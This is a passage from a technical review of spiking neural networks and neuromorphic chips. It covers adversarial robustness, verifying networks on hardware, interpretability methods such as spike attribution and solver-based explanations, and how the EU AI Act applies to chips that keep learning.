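|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wang and colleagues | 93.3 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| None | Liu and colleagues | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Threshold guarding | Wang and colleagues | 88.8 | 71.4 | 6.1 |
| Threshold guarding | Liu and colleagues | 89.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | Wang and colleagues | 91.3 | 74.3 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial training | Liu and colleagues | 91.2 | 18.9 | 18.6 |

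Threshold guarding alone gave almost no protection in the second test. The teams may have set up the single-step attack differently, and Liu and colleagues ran the networks for eight time steps instead of four. But the two teams got nearly the same results for adversarial training under the ten-step attack, so the second test was not harsher on everything. Much of the robustness measured in the first test probably came from attacks that were too weak.

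Liu and colleagues propose a defence that rounds each pixel up or down at random. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 60 per cent and 0 otherwise, so its average stays at 0.3. Used alone, this defence raised accuracy under the ten-step attack from 0 to 9.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on normal images from 94.1 to 89.0 per cent. Combining it with a stronger form of adversarial training gave 33.7 per cent accuracy under attack.

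Even these gains may be smaller than they appear. An attack that adapts its step size is usually at least as strong as the ordinary ten-step attack, but it did noticeably less damage to the randomised networks. This suggests the randomness interferes with the attacker's search, and an attacker who averaged over many random versions of the image might do better.

Spiking networks are therefore not naturally robust to deliberate attacks. Undefended networks get almost every attacked image wrong, and the best defences here still leave about two in three wrong.

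### From the model to the chip

A proof covers the equations the engineer gave the solver, so it applies to a chip only if the chip follows the same equations, including the reset rule, the rounding and the order of operations. A proof about the simulated Braille network, for example, would not have applied to Loihi 2, where the network's accuracy almost halved. For TrueNorth, or for Loihi 2 with learning off, an engineer can avoid this mismatch by writing the chip's exact whole-number arithmetic into the constraints. A safety margin is also wise, because common solvers use rounded decimals and can place a potential that is almost exactly at the threshold on the wrong side of it.

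Software can break the match too. Dikmen found that 531 of the speech classifier's answers changed when the same recordings were processed in a different order. The program handled recordings in batches, and the neurons' response to one recording affected the others in its batch. Once Dikmen separated the recordings, the order made no difference. Switching between a CPU and a GPU mattered much less. The two agreed on 99.9 per cent of the 25,820 moves that had changed the network's answer, and all 13 weak recordings remained weak.

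On SpiNNaker, the constraints also have to allow for spikes that arrive late or not at all. In the two-step example, the neuron is certain to fire if *a* arrives twice, but if one of those packets is lost, its potential never exceeds 0.7. Losing an inhibitory packet can instead cause a spike that the proof had ruled out. If any of 100 packets may be lost, there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so an engineer would have to assume a limit, such as no more than three lost packets per step. For a robot, somebody then has to check during the run that losses stay within that limit, because SpiNNaker's report at the end comes too late.

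Proofs about analogue neurons need ranges instead of exact values. The proof that the neuron never fires without *a* holds for any threshold above 0.665, so ordinary mismatch would not affect it. The finding that *a* followed by *b* produces no spike is much more fragile, because the potential reaches 0.98, so a threshold only 3 per cent too low would make it false. If the weights drift, as they do in phase-change memory, the proof has to cover every value they might reach before the next check.

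Random noise has no strict upper limit, so an engineer can prove only that a fault is unlikely. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affects the potential at each step, a neuron at 0.665 fires by mistake about once in 100 billion steps, and one at 0.98 about once in three. A million neurons at 0.665, updated a thousand times a second, would still produce a false spike about every 100 seconds.

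Learning causes the most trouble, because a proof for one set of weights does not cover the next. Verifying the network again after every update is impractical when a proof takes seconds or hours and the chip updates its weights many times a second. An engineer could instead prove the property for all weights within a certain range and have the chip keep its weights inside that range. This makes the proof much harder, because the weights become unknowns too. A narrow range also limits what the chip can learn.

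A simple limit on the output is easier to enforce with a small digital circuit placed after the network. The circuit can cut off any value outside the permitted range, whatever noise, drift or learning has done to the neurons. It guarantees nothing else, so a cruise controller can keep within its permitted acceleration and still speed up when it should brake.

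## Explaining what a spiking network has computed

To explain a single decision, such as why a controller braked at a particular moment, researchers need more than a proof that it stays within its limits. They often start with attribution, which assigns each input feature or spike a share of the responsibility for an output. They also use other methods to look for neurons, or groups of neurons, that represent something a person would recognise. Researchers developed most of these methods for ordinary networks, whose units output one number per input. The methods need adapting for spiking neurons, which output a series of pulses and silences.

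### Heatmaps from the gaps between spikes

A common form of attribution for image networks is a heatmap of the regions that influenced the answer. Grad-CAM, a standard method, calculates the heatmap from gradients, but a spiking network has only surrogate gradients. In *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, Kim and Panda (2021) found that errors in the surrogate gradients build up from layer to layer and blur the heatmap.

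Their alternative, the Spike Activation Map or SAM, needs no gradients. It relies on an observation from neuroscience that spikes close together are more likely to make the next neuron fire. At each time step $t$, a neuron that fires receives a score based on its earlier spikes at times $t'$:

$$N(t) = \sum_{t' < t} e^{-\gamma (t-t')}$$

A neuron that is silent at that step scores zero. The program adds up the scores of all the neurons that receive input from the same part of the image. Suppose $e^{-\gamma}$ is 0.9 and two neurons fire at that step. If one also fired one and two steps earlier, it scores 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the other's only earlier spikes were ten and eleven steps before, it scores 0.66. A chip that can only run networks, not train them, could calculate this with little extra circuitry.

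Kim and Panda judged SAM mainly by comparing its maps with Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. This is weak evidence, because the two networks may use different parts of a picture, in which case an accurate map of the spiking network would count as an error. The comparison also used whichever time step matched best. SAM produces the same map whatever answer the network gives, since it uses neither the output nor the weights that lead to it. Kim and Panda found that attacking the images hardly changed the maps and take this as a sign of robustness, but if an attack changes the answer and hardly changes the map, the map doesn't explain the answer.

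### Adding weights and silence

*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) extended SAM's score into a method called Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA). TSA multiplies each neuron's score by its outgoing weights, layer by layer, and then by the probability the network gives each possible answer, calculated from the output neurons' potentials. A step at which a neuron fires adds $e^{-\gamma(t-t')}$ to its score, and in one version a silent step subtracts that amount divided by $B$, the number of neurons in the layer.

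A network of three neurons is enough to compare the methods. Neurons *a* and *b* feed an output neuron through weights of 0.7 and −0.5. The output neuron keeps 0.9 of its potential from one step to the next and fires when its potential exceeds 1. If *a* fires at steps two and three while *b* stays silent, the potential reaches 0.7 and then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.33, so the output neuron fires. If *b* also fires at both steps, the potential reaches only 0.38. The table gives the scores at step three, with $e^{-\gamma}$ = 0.9 and $B$ = 2. With a single output neuron, the probability is 1 and can be left out.

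| Method | *a*, when *b* is silent | *b*, when silent | *a*, when *b* fires | *b*, when firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TSA, spikes only | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.95 |
| TSA, with silence | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.05 | −0.75 |

SAM gives *a* and *b* equal scores when both fire, although *b* inhibited the output neuron. The spikes-only version of TSA gets the signs right, and here its scores add up exactly to the potential (1.33 and 0.38). But it gives *b* no credit for staying silent, even though one spike from *b* at any of the three steps would have stopped the output neuron from firing. Only the last version does, and the size of that credit is somewhat arbitrary, because dividing by $B$ is a rough way to make silence count for less than a spike.

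### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful if the features it ranks highly are the ones the network used. Nguyen and colleagues tested faithfulness on a network that used recordings from on-off sensors in two people's homes to identify activities such as sleeping or eating breakfast. They inverted the highest-ranked stretches of input, each up to ten seconds long, one after another, turning spikes into silence and vice versa. The table shows the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A low value means that accuracy fell quickly, as it should if the ranking is right.

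| Network | SAM | TSA, spikes only | TSA, with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Two layers | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 |
| Three layers | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

Counting silence helped a lot, while adding the weights alone helped clearly only in the smallest network. Part of the advantage of counting silence may come from the test, because reversing a silent stretch makes an idle sensor fire continuously, which may confuse a network more than removing a few real spikes.

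In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled every stretch with a score of zero and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The version that counts silence scored between 0.957 and 1, compared with 0.553 to 0.649 for SAM. But that version gives almost every stretch a nonzero score, so there was probably very little to shuffle.

These networks were small, with at most 100 hidden neurons, and their balanced accuracy was only about 50 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for always guessing the most common activity. TSA would also need changes before it could explain a network with dozens of layers, because multiplying many numbers between −1 and 1 makes the scores shrink and flip sign from one moment to the next.

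*Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* returns to using gradients. It also notes that SAM works only on convolutional layers, and retests SAM by altering the input, which is a more direct check than comparing heatmaps.

### An exact explanation from a solver

Attribution scores are estimates, but for a simple enough network a solver can calculate an explanation that is certain to be correct. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier did this in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (April 2026) for networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used two types of network, one with weights of 0 or 1 and the other with weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a single hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons.

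Kar and colleagues give each neuron one true-or-false variable per time step, which is true if the neuron fires. Each variable has a formula that specifies which other spikes would make it true. Together the formulas form a causal model, in which anyone can change one variable and work out what follows.

The explanation is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other pixels have. To find it, the program starts with all the pixels and removes them one at a time. After each removal, the solver checks whether the remaining pixels still guarantee the same answer. If they don't, the program puts the pixel back.

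For example, a neuron might have four input pixels, all on, with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and a threshold of 2. The program can drop pixel 1, because pixels 2 and 3 are enough to make the neuron fire. It can't then drop pixel 2 or 3, but it can drop pixel 4, which has no effect. This leaves pixels 2 and 3 as the explanation. If the program had started with pixel 3, it would have ended with pixels 1 and 2, which is an equally valid explanation. Both explanations are minimal, meaning that no pixel can be removed from either, but a minimal explanation may not be the only one or the shortest.

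The table shows the average size of the explanations and the time needed to find one. Accuracy depends on how the program turned pixels into spikes. The networks with weights of 0 and 1 had to distinguish only the digits 1, 5 and 9.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Digits | Accuracy (%) | Pixels in explanation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 8 | 3 | 93.4 or 95.3 | 98 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 16 | 3 | 91.7 or 94.6 | 214 | 8 |
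| 0, 1 | 32 | 3 | 93.6 or 94.3 | 164 | 8 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 32 | 10 | 85.0 or 91.1 | 280 | 60 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 64 | 10 | 86.1 or 92.0 | 432 | 47 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 128 | 10 | 87.0 or 92.2 | 437 | 16 |

These times are for a solver that handles whole-number arithmetic. A solver limited to true-or-false logic took 6 to 11 hours on the three-digit networks, because its formulas have to cover every combination of inputs that could reach a threshold. With either solver, the total time can grow much faster than the number of pixels, because a single check can take far longer in a larger network. Kar and colleagues argue that the method scales well, but their argument rests on the number of checks, which grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

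### The comparison with SHAP

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, estimates each feature's importance by varying the inputs and observing the output, without using the network's internal structure. Kar and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the pixels it marked as important with 10,000 samples, and 37 per cent with a million, had no connection to the hidden layer and so could not have affected the output. The solver's explanations cannot include such pixels.

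This is a fault in SHAP, but anyone who has the weights can easily fix it by deleting the unconnected pixels from the list. More importantly, a list of SHAP scores doesn't guarantee the answer, as the solver's explanation does.

To get this guarantee, Kar and colleagues left out the leak, which makes the causal model harder to build, and avoided timing codes, which need more time steps. Their networks for recognising all ten digits ran for at most four steps and misclassified at least 8 per cent of digits, while the analogue chip BrainScaleS-2 misclassified 2.4 per cent. Each explanation also covers only the pixels at one chosen step, so it can't attribute the result to a spike that arrived earlier. A list of 437 pixels, more than half the picture, is also hard for a person to learn anything from.

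### Groups of neurons that fire together

Pixels explain an answer in terms of the network's input. To show how a larger network forms its answer internally, *Rare Events, Real Signals* (Papadopouli, 2026) borrows a method from brain research for finding neurons that spike together more often than expected by chance.

The network had 11.2 million weights and sorted small photographs into 100 categories with 72 per cent accuracy. Papadopouli showed it 10,000 photographs for four time steps each and recorded several thousand neurons per layer. Each neuron's group is the set of neurons in the previous layer that tend to fire at the same time steps as it does. To estimate how many coincidences would occur by chance, the program shifted the recordings against each other 150 times and measured the coincidences that remained. Between 7 and 14 per cent of the neuron pairs passed a strict threshold.

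A neuron typically stayed silent until about 5 to 16 per cent of its group fired at once, then rapidly became more likely to fire. These moments made up only roughly the top 8 per cent of the group's activity, but in the deeper layers they were when a neuron's spikes reliably indicated what was in the picture. The number of group members that fired predicted the neuron's response almost as well as knowing which ones had fired. An inspector might therefore be able to follow one count per group instead of thousands of separate spikes.

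Random noise and deliberate attacks on the images disturbed this pattern most in the early and middle layers. Neurons that carried a lot of information about the category were more stable under attack than the others. When Papadopouli shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the characteristic response disappeared and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups, so learning must have shaped both.

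These results don't show that the groups do the computing. Two neurons that both respond to fur will fire together whether or not one drives the other, and the groups include neurons with no direct connection to the neuron they are used to predict. Many of the figures also cover only neurons whose response fitted the expected curve well. A direct test would be to silence a group, or force it to fire, and see whether the network's answer changes. Papadopouli leaves such tests for later work.

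### One module for each answer

Some researchers build the structure in from the start instead of searching for it afterwards. Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, divide the later layers of a network into separate "experts", one for each possible answer, with no connections between them. Training rewards activity in the right expert and penalises it elsewhere. For each example, the loss is

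$$L = \log\frac{\text{total activity}}{\text{activity in the correct expert}}$$

The loss is 0.22 if the correct expert produces 8 of 10 units of activity, and 0.69 if it produces only 5. The weights are trained in an ordinary network and then transferred to a spiking one.

The divided network classified handwritten digits with 98.2 per cent accuracy using about 272,000 weights, and a fully connected version with 460,000 weights did about equally well. On small colour photographs in ten categories, the divided network reached only about 66 per cent.

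Bazhenov and colleagues say that the origin of any decision is unambiguous, because an inspector can see which expert was active. But each expert stands for one answer, so knowing that expert 3 was active adds little to knowing that the network's output was "3", and doesn't explain why the network classified the picture that way. All the experts also share the same first layers, which are as hard to interpret as any others. Dividing the network into experts is more useful for editing, since an engineer can remove or retrain one expert without altering the calculations in the rest.

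Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, make a similar argument about hardware. GPUs can exchange large amounts of data quickly, which encourages networks in which everything influences everything else. A chip with slow, narrow connections would force designers to keep each function in one place, and more capable nodes could make up for the reduced communication. They reason by analogy with decision trees, which split on one feature at a time and are easy to follow.

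The analogy is weaker for brains, which have slow connections and are still very hard to understand. Seet and colleagues reply that biological neurons compute functions that don't match the ones people use in mathematics. That may be true, but more capable nodes on a chip could cause the same problem. They also point out that control doesn't always need understanding. Without knowing the full mechanism, doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating one part of the brain, and engineers can steer a language model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations.

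### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as whether a picture contains an animal, from the activity of one layer. For a spiking network, the researcher first has to decide what input the probe receives. Spike counts are compact but leave out timing. Using every time step keeps the timing, but 1,000 neurons over 30 steps give 30,000 inputs, so the probe needs many more examples to avoid fitting chance patterns. A running trace that fades after each spike, like the one in SAM's formula, is a compromise. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

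Ablation means disabling a neuron and checking whether the network's answer changes. In a spiking network, the obvious way to disable a neuron is to block its spikes. But a neuron that rarely fires will seem unimportant on most inputs, so researchers need to test inputs that activate it. Silence can also carry information, so blocking a neuron's spikes may send a misleading signal instead of removing one. Replacing its output with random spikes at its usual rate avoids this, though the test then needs many repetitions.

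Activation patching copies a piece of activity from one run into another. If the second run gives the first run's answer, that activity was enough to make the difference. With spikes, the copy has to preserve the timing. The leaky neuron from the earlier example fires if two inputs of 0.6 arrive three steps apart, but not four. Suppose the first input comes from neuron *c*, which fires at step two in one run and step one in the other, while the second input always arrives at step five. Neuron *c* fires once in both runs, so copying its spike count changes nothing. Replacing its spike at step one with the spike at step two makes the receiving neuron fire.

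Patching also requires deciding whether to replace a neuron's hidden state along with its spikes. If the researcher replaces the spikes but not the membrane potential, the neuron's later behaviour still depends on the original run. Noise and incomplete recordings make patching even harder on analogue chips.

Seet and colleagues describe a stricter standard for patching. Researchers first write down a simple causal model of what the network is doing, and the explanation passes only if that model correctly predicts the result of each swap. The standard is not specific to ordinary networks, so researchers could apply it to a spiking network on a digital chip that replays runs exactly.

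### Sparse autoencoders

Networks often represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a second network that learns to rebuild the activations at one point in the first, using only a few of its own "features" at a time. In a common version, training minimises

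$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ the strength of each feature, and $D$ a table of the pattern of activity that belongs to each feature. The second term keeps most features switched off. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that the method assumes activations are sums of features. Individual spikes break this assumption. Suppose a neuron responds to both "red" and "striped", which each add 0.35 to its potential at every step. An ordinary unit would output 0.35 for one feature and 0.7 for both, which an autoencoder can split. A spiking neuron outputs 0 or 1 at any step, whether one feature is present or both. Spike counts over several steps do add up in this example. If the neuron has no leak, fires when its potential exceeds 1 and then subtracts 1,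 it fires three times in ten steps for one feature and six times for both.

An autoencoder should therefore work on spike counts from a rate-coded network. For a timing code, it would have to take whole stretches of activity as input. The same pattern arriving one step later would then look like a different feature, unless the designer built in tolerance for shifts. Training on membrane potentials is another option, but they drop suddenly after every spike because the neuron resets, even if the input hasn't changed.

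SpikingBrain and the other spiking language models described earlier avoid most of these problems because their spikes encode whole numbers. A researcher could train an autoencoder on those numbers much as on an ordinary model's activations. But nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder for a spiking language model, or a circuit analysis, which traces how features in one layer produce features in the next. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) may be the nearest example. It applies a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary transformer trained on recordings from living neurons in the visual cortex. The gap is probably due more to how few people work on spiking language models than to any technical barrier.

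### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Spiking networks resemble brains, so neuroscience's tools are natural ones to try on them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested such tools on a system whose workings are fully known, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record everything without noise and disable any transistor, which no one can do with a brain.

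The researchers treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. The table compares some of the results with what engineers know about the chip.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game; each is part of a simple function such as addition |
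| Comparing activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | Those transistors have no direct role in setting it |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Found that the registers affect the accumulator, but missed the reverse effect in Pitfall | Each affects the other |
| Reducing all activity to six underlying signals | Some matched the clock and the read-write signal | Both are real, but don't explain how the chip processes information |

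Electrical engineering students learn that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. None of the methods revealed that cycle, and neither did the complete wiring diagram. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) had already used the wiring of one region to sort its transistors into types that a chip designer would recognise, including those that store a value. Jonas and Kording accept this result but consider it far short of explaining how the processor works.

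*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study had enough data but lacked a theory, formed in advance, of which structures do which job. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) accepts the result and suggests that researchers studying tinnitus should also test their methods on systems they fully understand.

Jonas and Kording note that they only watched the games start up, and that making the chip repeat one operation could have made the lesions more informative. The processor is also an awkward stand-in for a trained network because it is a general-purpose machine, and the instructions that make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall are in the game's memory, not in the transistors. A network trained to recognise digits has no separate program, so disabling one of its neurons may be more revealing. The study also did not try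 activation patching. Swapping a register's contents between two runs would probably have revealed its role quickly.

The study is still a useful warning about results like Papadopouli's. She found weak correlations between pairs of neurons, and responses much like those in the visual cortex of mice. The processor had the same kind of weak correlations and activity that looked brain-like, although it works nothing like a brain, so resemblance to a brain is not evidence that a method has found the parts that matter. A better test would be to apply the method to a spiking network with a known design, such as the one that solves physics equations on Loihi 2, and see whether it recovers that design from the spikes alone.

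### Do sparse spikes help more than timing hurts?

Sparse activity leaves less to inspect. Neurons in Papadopouli's network fired an average of 0.072 times per picture, so a layer of 8,192 neurons would produce about 590 spikes. Spikes are also easy to record exactly.

But a neuron that rarely fires doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning. It may respond to only one picture in a hundred and still fire for both cats and lorries. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes this point about an earlier design for ordinary networks, which reduced average activity but could hide neurons with several meanings instead of removing them. Its own design allows only a fixed number of neurons to be active at once, which is meant to make each one specialise. Spiking networks usually have no such limit. And if silence matters as much as Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest, the 590 spikes are only part of the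 explanation.

Timing adds a difficulty that ordinary networks mostly lack, and Bazhenov and colleagues say it makes spiking networks "exceedingly difficult" to interpret. The two clearest forms of explanation here avoid this difficulty, because Kar and colleagues chose not to use timing codes and Bazhenov and colleagues trained their experts as ordinary networks. So most of the evidence that spiking networks can be easy to interpret comes from networks that make little use of timing.

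Spiking networks differ in how much they rely on timing. An inspector can measure this before choosing a method by shuffling the times of each neuron's spikes while keeping the number of spikes the same. If the answers hardly change, the network relies mainly on counts, and tools for ordinary networks should work with few changes. If accuracy falls sharply, any explanation based only on counts will leave out something the network uses. The gesture-recognition networks that failed when an attacker moved fewer than 2 per cent of their input spikes could well depend on timing.

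## A proposal to change AI rules for neuromorphic systems

Timing makes spiking networks harder to explain, and a chip that learns can change after an inspector has examined it. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that AI regulation is unprepared for such systems. They concentrate on the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, and a voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. In their view, both assume networks that stay the same after training and run on conventional chips. They see three gaps:

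- *Compute thresholds.* Regulators use the amount of computation as a rough sign of how capable and risky a model is. A chip that works only when spikes arrive performs few of the operations that such rules count, so a powerful system could escape them.
- *Weight inspection.* Auditors expect weights that they can read and keep on file. If a chip changes its weights while it runs, its certificate soon describes a different network.
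- *Dataset records.* Developers have to document their training data. A chip that learns from its surroundings has no separate training phase, so it becomes unclear who consented to the use of their data and where a bias came from.

Kashif and colleagues conclude that neuromorphic systems are hard to audit by any of the usual methods, which are testing outputs, inspecting weights and reviewing development records. They want auditors to study a network's dynamics instead. Auditors would look for attractors, which are patterns of activity that a network settles into from many starting points. They would also measure how closely neurons fire or oscillate together, and how large a disturbance the network can absorb before its behaviour changes.

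A single neuron illustrates that last measurement, the stability margin. If the neuron keeps 0.9 of its potential at each step and receives a constant input of 0.09, its potential settles at 0.9. With a threshold of 1, it never fires at that input, but it fires regularly if the input rises above 0.1. An ordinary test at 0.09 would show a silent neuron, while an auditor who measured the margin would learn that an input 12 per cent larger is enough to make it fire.

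This kind of analysis would suit controllers with feedback, but Kashif and colleagues do not work through an example audit or set a standard that a system would have to meet. They also dismiss heatmaps of spiking activity as too complex for people to understand, although methods such as Temporal Spike Attribution already assign scores to spikes in small networks. Measuring synchrony also has limits, since the groups of neurons Papadopouli studied fired together without necessarily driving one another.

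### The proposed remedies

Kashif and colleagues propose two new measurements and three changes to how governments regulate:

- *Energy per inference.* Makers of chips for small devices would publish the energy needed to produce one output on a standard benchmark, building on the NeuroBench framework.
- *Weight-change ratio.* A chip would raise a one-bit flag whenever its learning rule changed a synapse. A log would record the number of flagged weights divided by the total number of weights. If the ratio passed a set limit, an operator could slow or isolate the system without ever seeing the weights.
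- *Rules that depend on the architecture.* Regulators would classify systems by whether their weights are fixed, keep learning or exist as analogue states, and adjust the risk assessment accordingly.
- *Controls built into the hardware.* These could include protected storage for audit logs, a way to trace records across many devices, and a fixed ceiling on energy use.
- *International coordination.* Governments would work through the OECD, common standards and research exchanges, and include regions that have had little say in setting standards.

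They also ask researchers to work with regulators and future users, such as healthcare workers. They want researchers to build auditing into their designs from the start and to publish how a system behaves when it is uncertain or adapting.

### What the EU threshold counts

Kashif and colleagues define FLOPs as floating-point operations per second, which is a speed, but the EU threshold is a total number of operations. According to the text in force on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer.

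The difference is large in practice. Intel advertises a peak of 20 quadrillion operations a second for Hala Point, which would need 16 years at that speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. Intel also quotes a rate of 380 trillion synapses a second. At that rate, counting two operations per synapse, Hala Point would need more than 400 years.

The paper's main example, IBM's NorthPole, has little to do with the threshold. NorthPole cannot train a model, so IBM had to train its language model on other hardware, where the operations can be counted in the usual way. The 72.7-fold energy advantage that Kashif and colleagues cite is for running the finished model.

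They also estimate, from "synaptic events", that NorthPole performs about 100 times fewer operations than an H100. But NorthPole doesn't use spikes, so a model with 3 billion weights needs about 6 billion operations per token on either chip, one multiplication and one addition for each weight.

Training operations can also be counted for spiking language models, because their developers train them on GPUs. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For the SpikingBrain model with 7 billion weights, trained on 150 billion tokens, that gives about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Training it from scratch would have needed about 50 times as many, or 3 × 10²³, which is still only 3 per cent of the threshold. SpikingBrain falls below the threshold because it is small, and an ordinary model of the same size would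 too.

Efficient chips such as NorthPole could also weaken the threshold by making it cheaper to use more computation when a model answers and less when it trains. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this shift among several ways around the threshold. The problem also exists on GPUs, however, and counting spikes would not solve it.

### Other routes to regulation

Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption. Under Article 51, a model also qualifies if tests show it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can amend the threshold as hardware becomes more efficient.

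*Annex XIII*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, lists the criteria for such a decision. They include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, and the amount of training computation, which the European Commission can estimate from cost, time or energy if there is no count of operations. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A large model trained on neuromorphic chips could therefore qualify even if nobody had counted its floating-point operations.

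The Commission would still have to find out about it. A fixed numerical threshold lets developers calculate in advance whether they will cross it. Without a usable count, more depends on what the developer discloses and what the Commission notices.

Most neuromorphic devices are outside these rules anyway. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which a camera that only recognises hand gestures can't do. If such a camera controlled something dangerous, the Act's rules for high-risk systems could apply. Those rules depend on what a system is for, regardless of how little computation it uses.

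Kashif and colleagues list a 2023 US executive order as binding law. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Ansari notes that the government revoked it in January 2025. Kashif and colleagues also list a Canadian bill as binding law, although it was only proposed.

### Systems that keep learning

TrueNorth and NorthPole cannot learn while they run, and an operator can leave learning off on Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker, but Kashif and colleagues write as if all neuromorphic chips learned continuously. The weights on all four chips are digital, so an auditor with access to the chip can read them exactly. Kashif and colleagues cite Intel's original Loihi to support their claim that updates are "inherently difficult to record, freeze, or reproduce", but Loihi is also digital, and Hajizada and colleagues report that a whole learning run repeats bit for bit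 when they fix the random numbers.

EU law also accounts for networks that change. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after any substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to it and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

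Kashif and colleagues do not discuss this exception, although it bears directly on their claim that learning makes certification obsolete. It is harder to say how precisely a provider has to describe the changes. For the object recogniser on Loihi 2, a provider could promise that the chip would store no more than 300 examples, never alter a stored example and always pass a fixed set of tests. If a learning rule kept adjusting every weight, the provider would have to set limits on the weights or the outputs and show that the system stayed within them.

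This is very difficult with the Pennsylvania circuit, which learns through its own physics, because its weights are hard to measure. The provider could limit the circuit's outputs and test it regularly, but could not prove that its internal changes matched the plan.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. If a robot mistook a bottle for a cup and used its own answer as the correct label, each new picture would strengthen the error. Hajizada and colleagues avoid this in their experiment by having a host computer supply the correct label.

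Dataset records are a more serious problem. Article 10 of the Act sets quality standards for the data used to develop a system, and these are hard to apply to data that arrive after the sale. A log of these later data could partly solve the problem. The object recogniser receives 1,280 numbers for each video frame. At one byte each and 30 frames a second, a complete log would take up about 3.3 gigabytes a day, which is manageable. But the log would also record everyone the camera had seen, which could create a privacy problem.

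The same problem can arise with a network on a GPU, which can also keep learning after it is sold. Neuromorphic chips make the problem more pressing because they can learn on very little power in a device that may have no internet connection.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

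Machinery law will mostly govern robots and other machines. The Omnibus removes them from the Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to machinery law, also by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also lists the kinds of AI that official testing bodies may seek approval to assess. One category is systems that "learn from their environment", and another covers emerging technologies that don't fit any other category. These categories partly achieve what Kashif and colleagues want from rules that depend on architecture, although they describe what a system does and how it works, not its hardware.

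Analogue hardware exposes a gap that these categories don't address. A high-risk system on sale before the new rules apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that if one unit was lawfully on sale by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Exempting later units makes sense for digital products, whose copies are identical. But Büchel and colleagues' simulations suggest that two phase-change chips with the same design and weight file can differ noticeably in how often they refuse harmful requests.

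The architecture-based rules that Kashif and colleagues propose would be useful for analogue chips. Regulators could require manufacturers to test each chip, or a large enough sample to show how much the chips vary. A category for all neuromorphic hardware would be too broad, because it would impose the same tests on NorthPole, which doesn't need them.

### Would the new measurements work?

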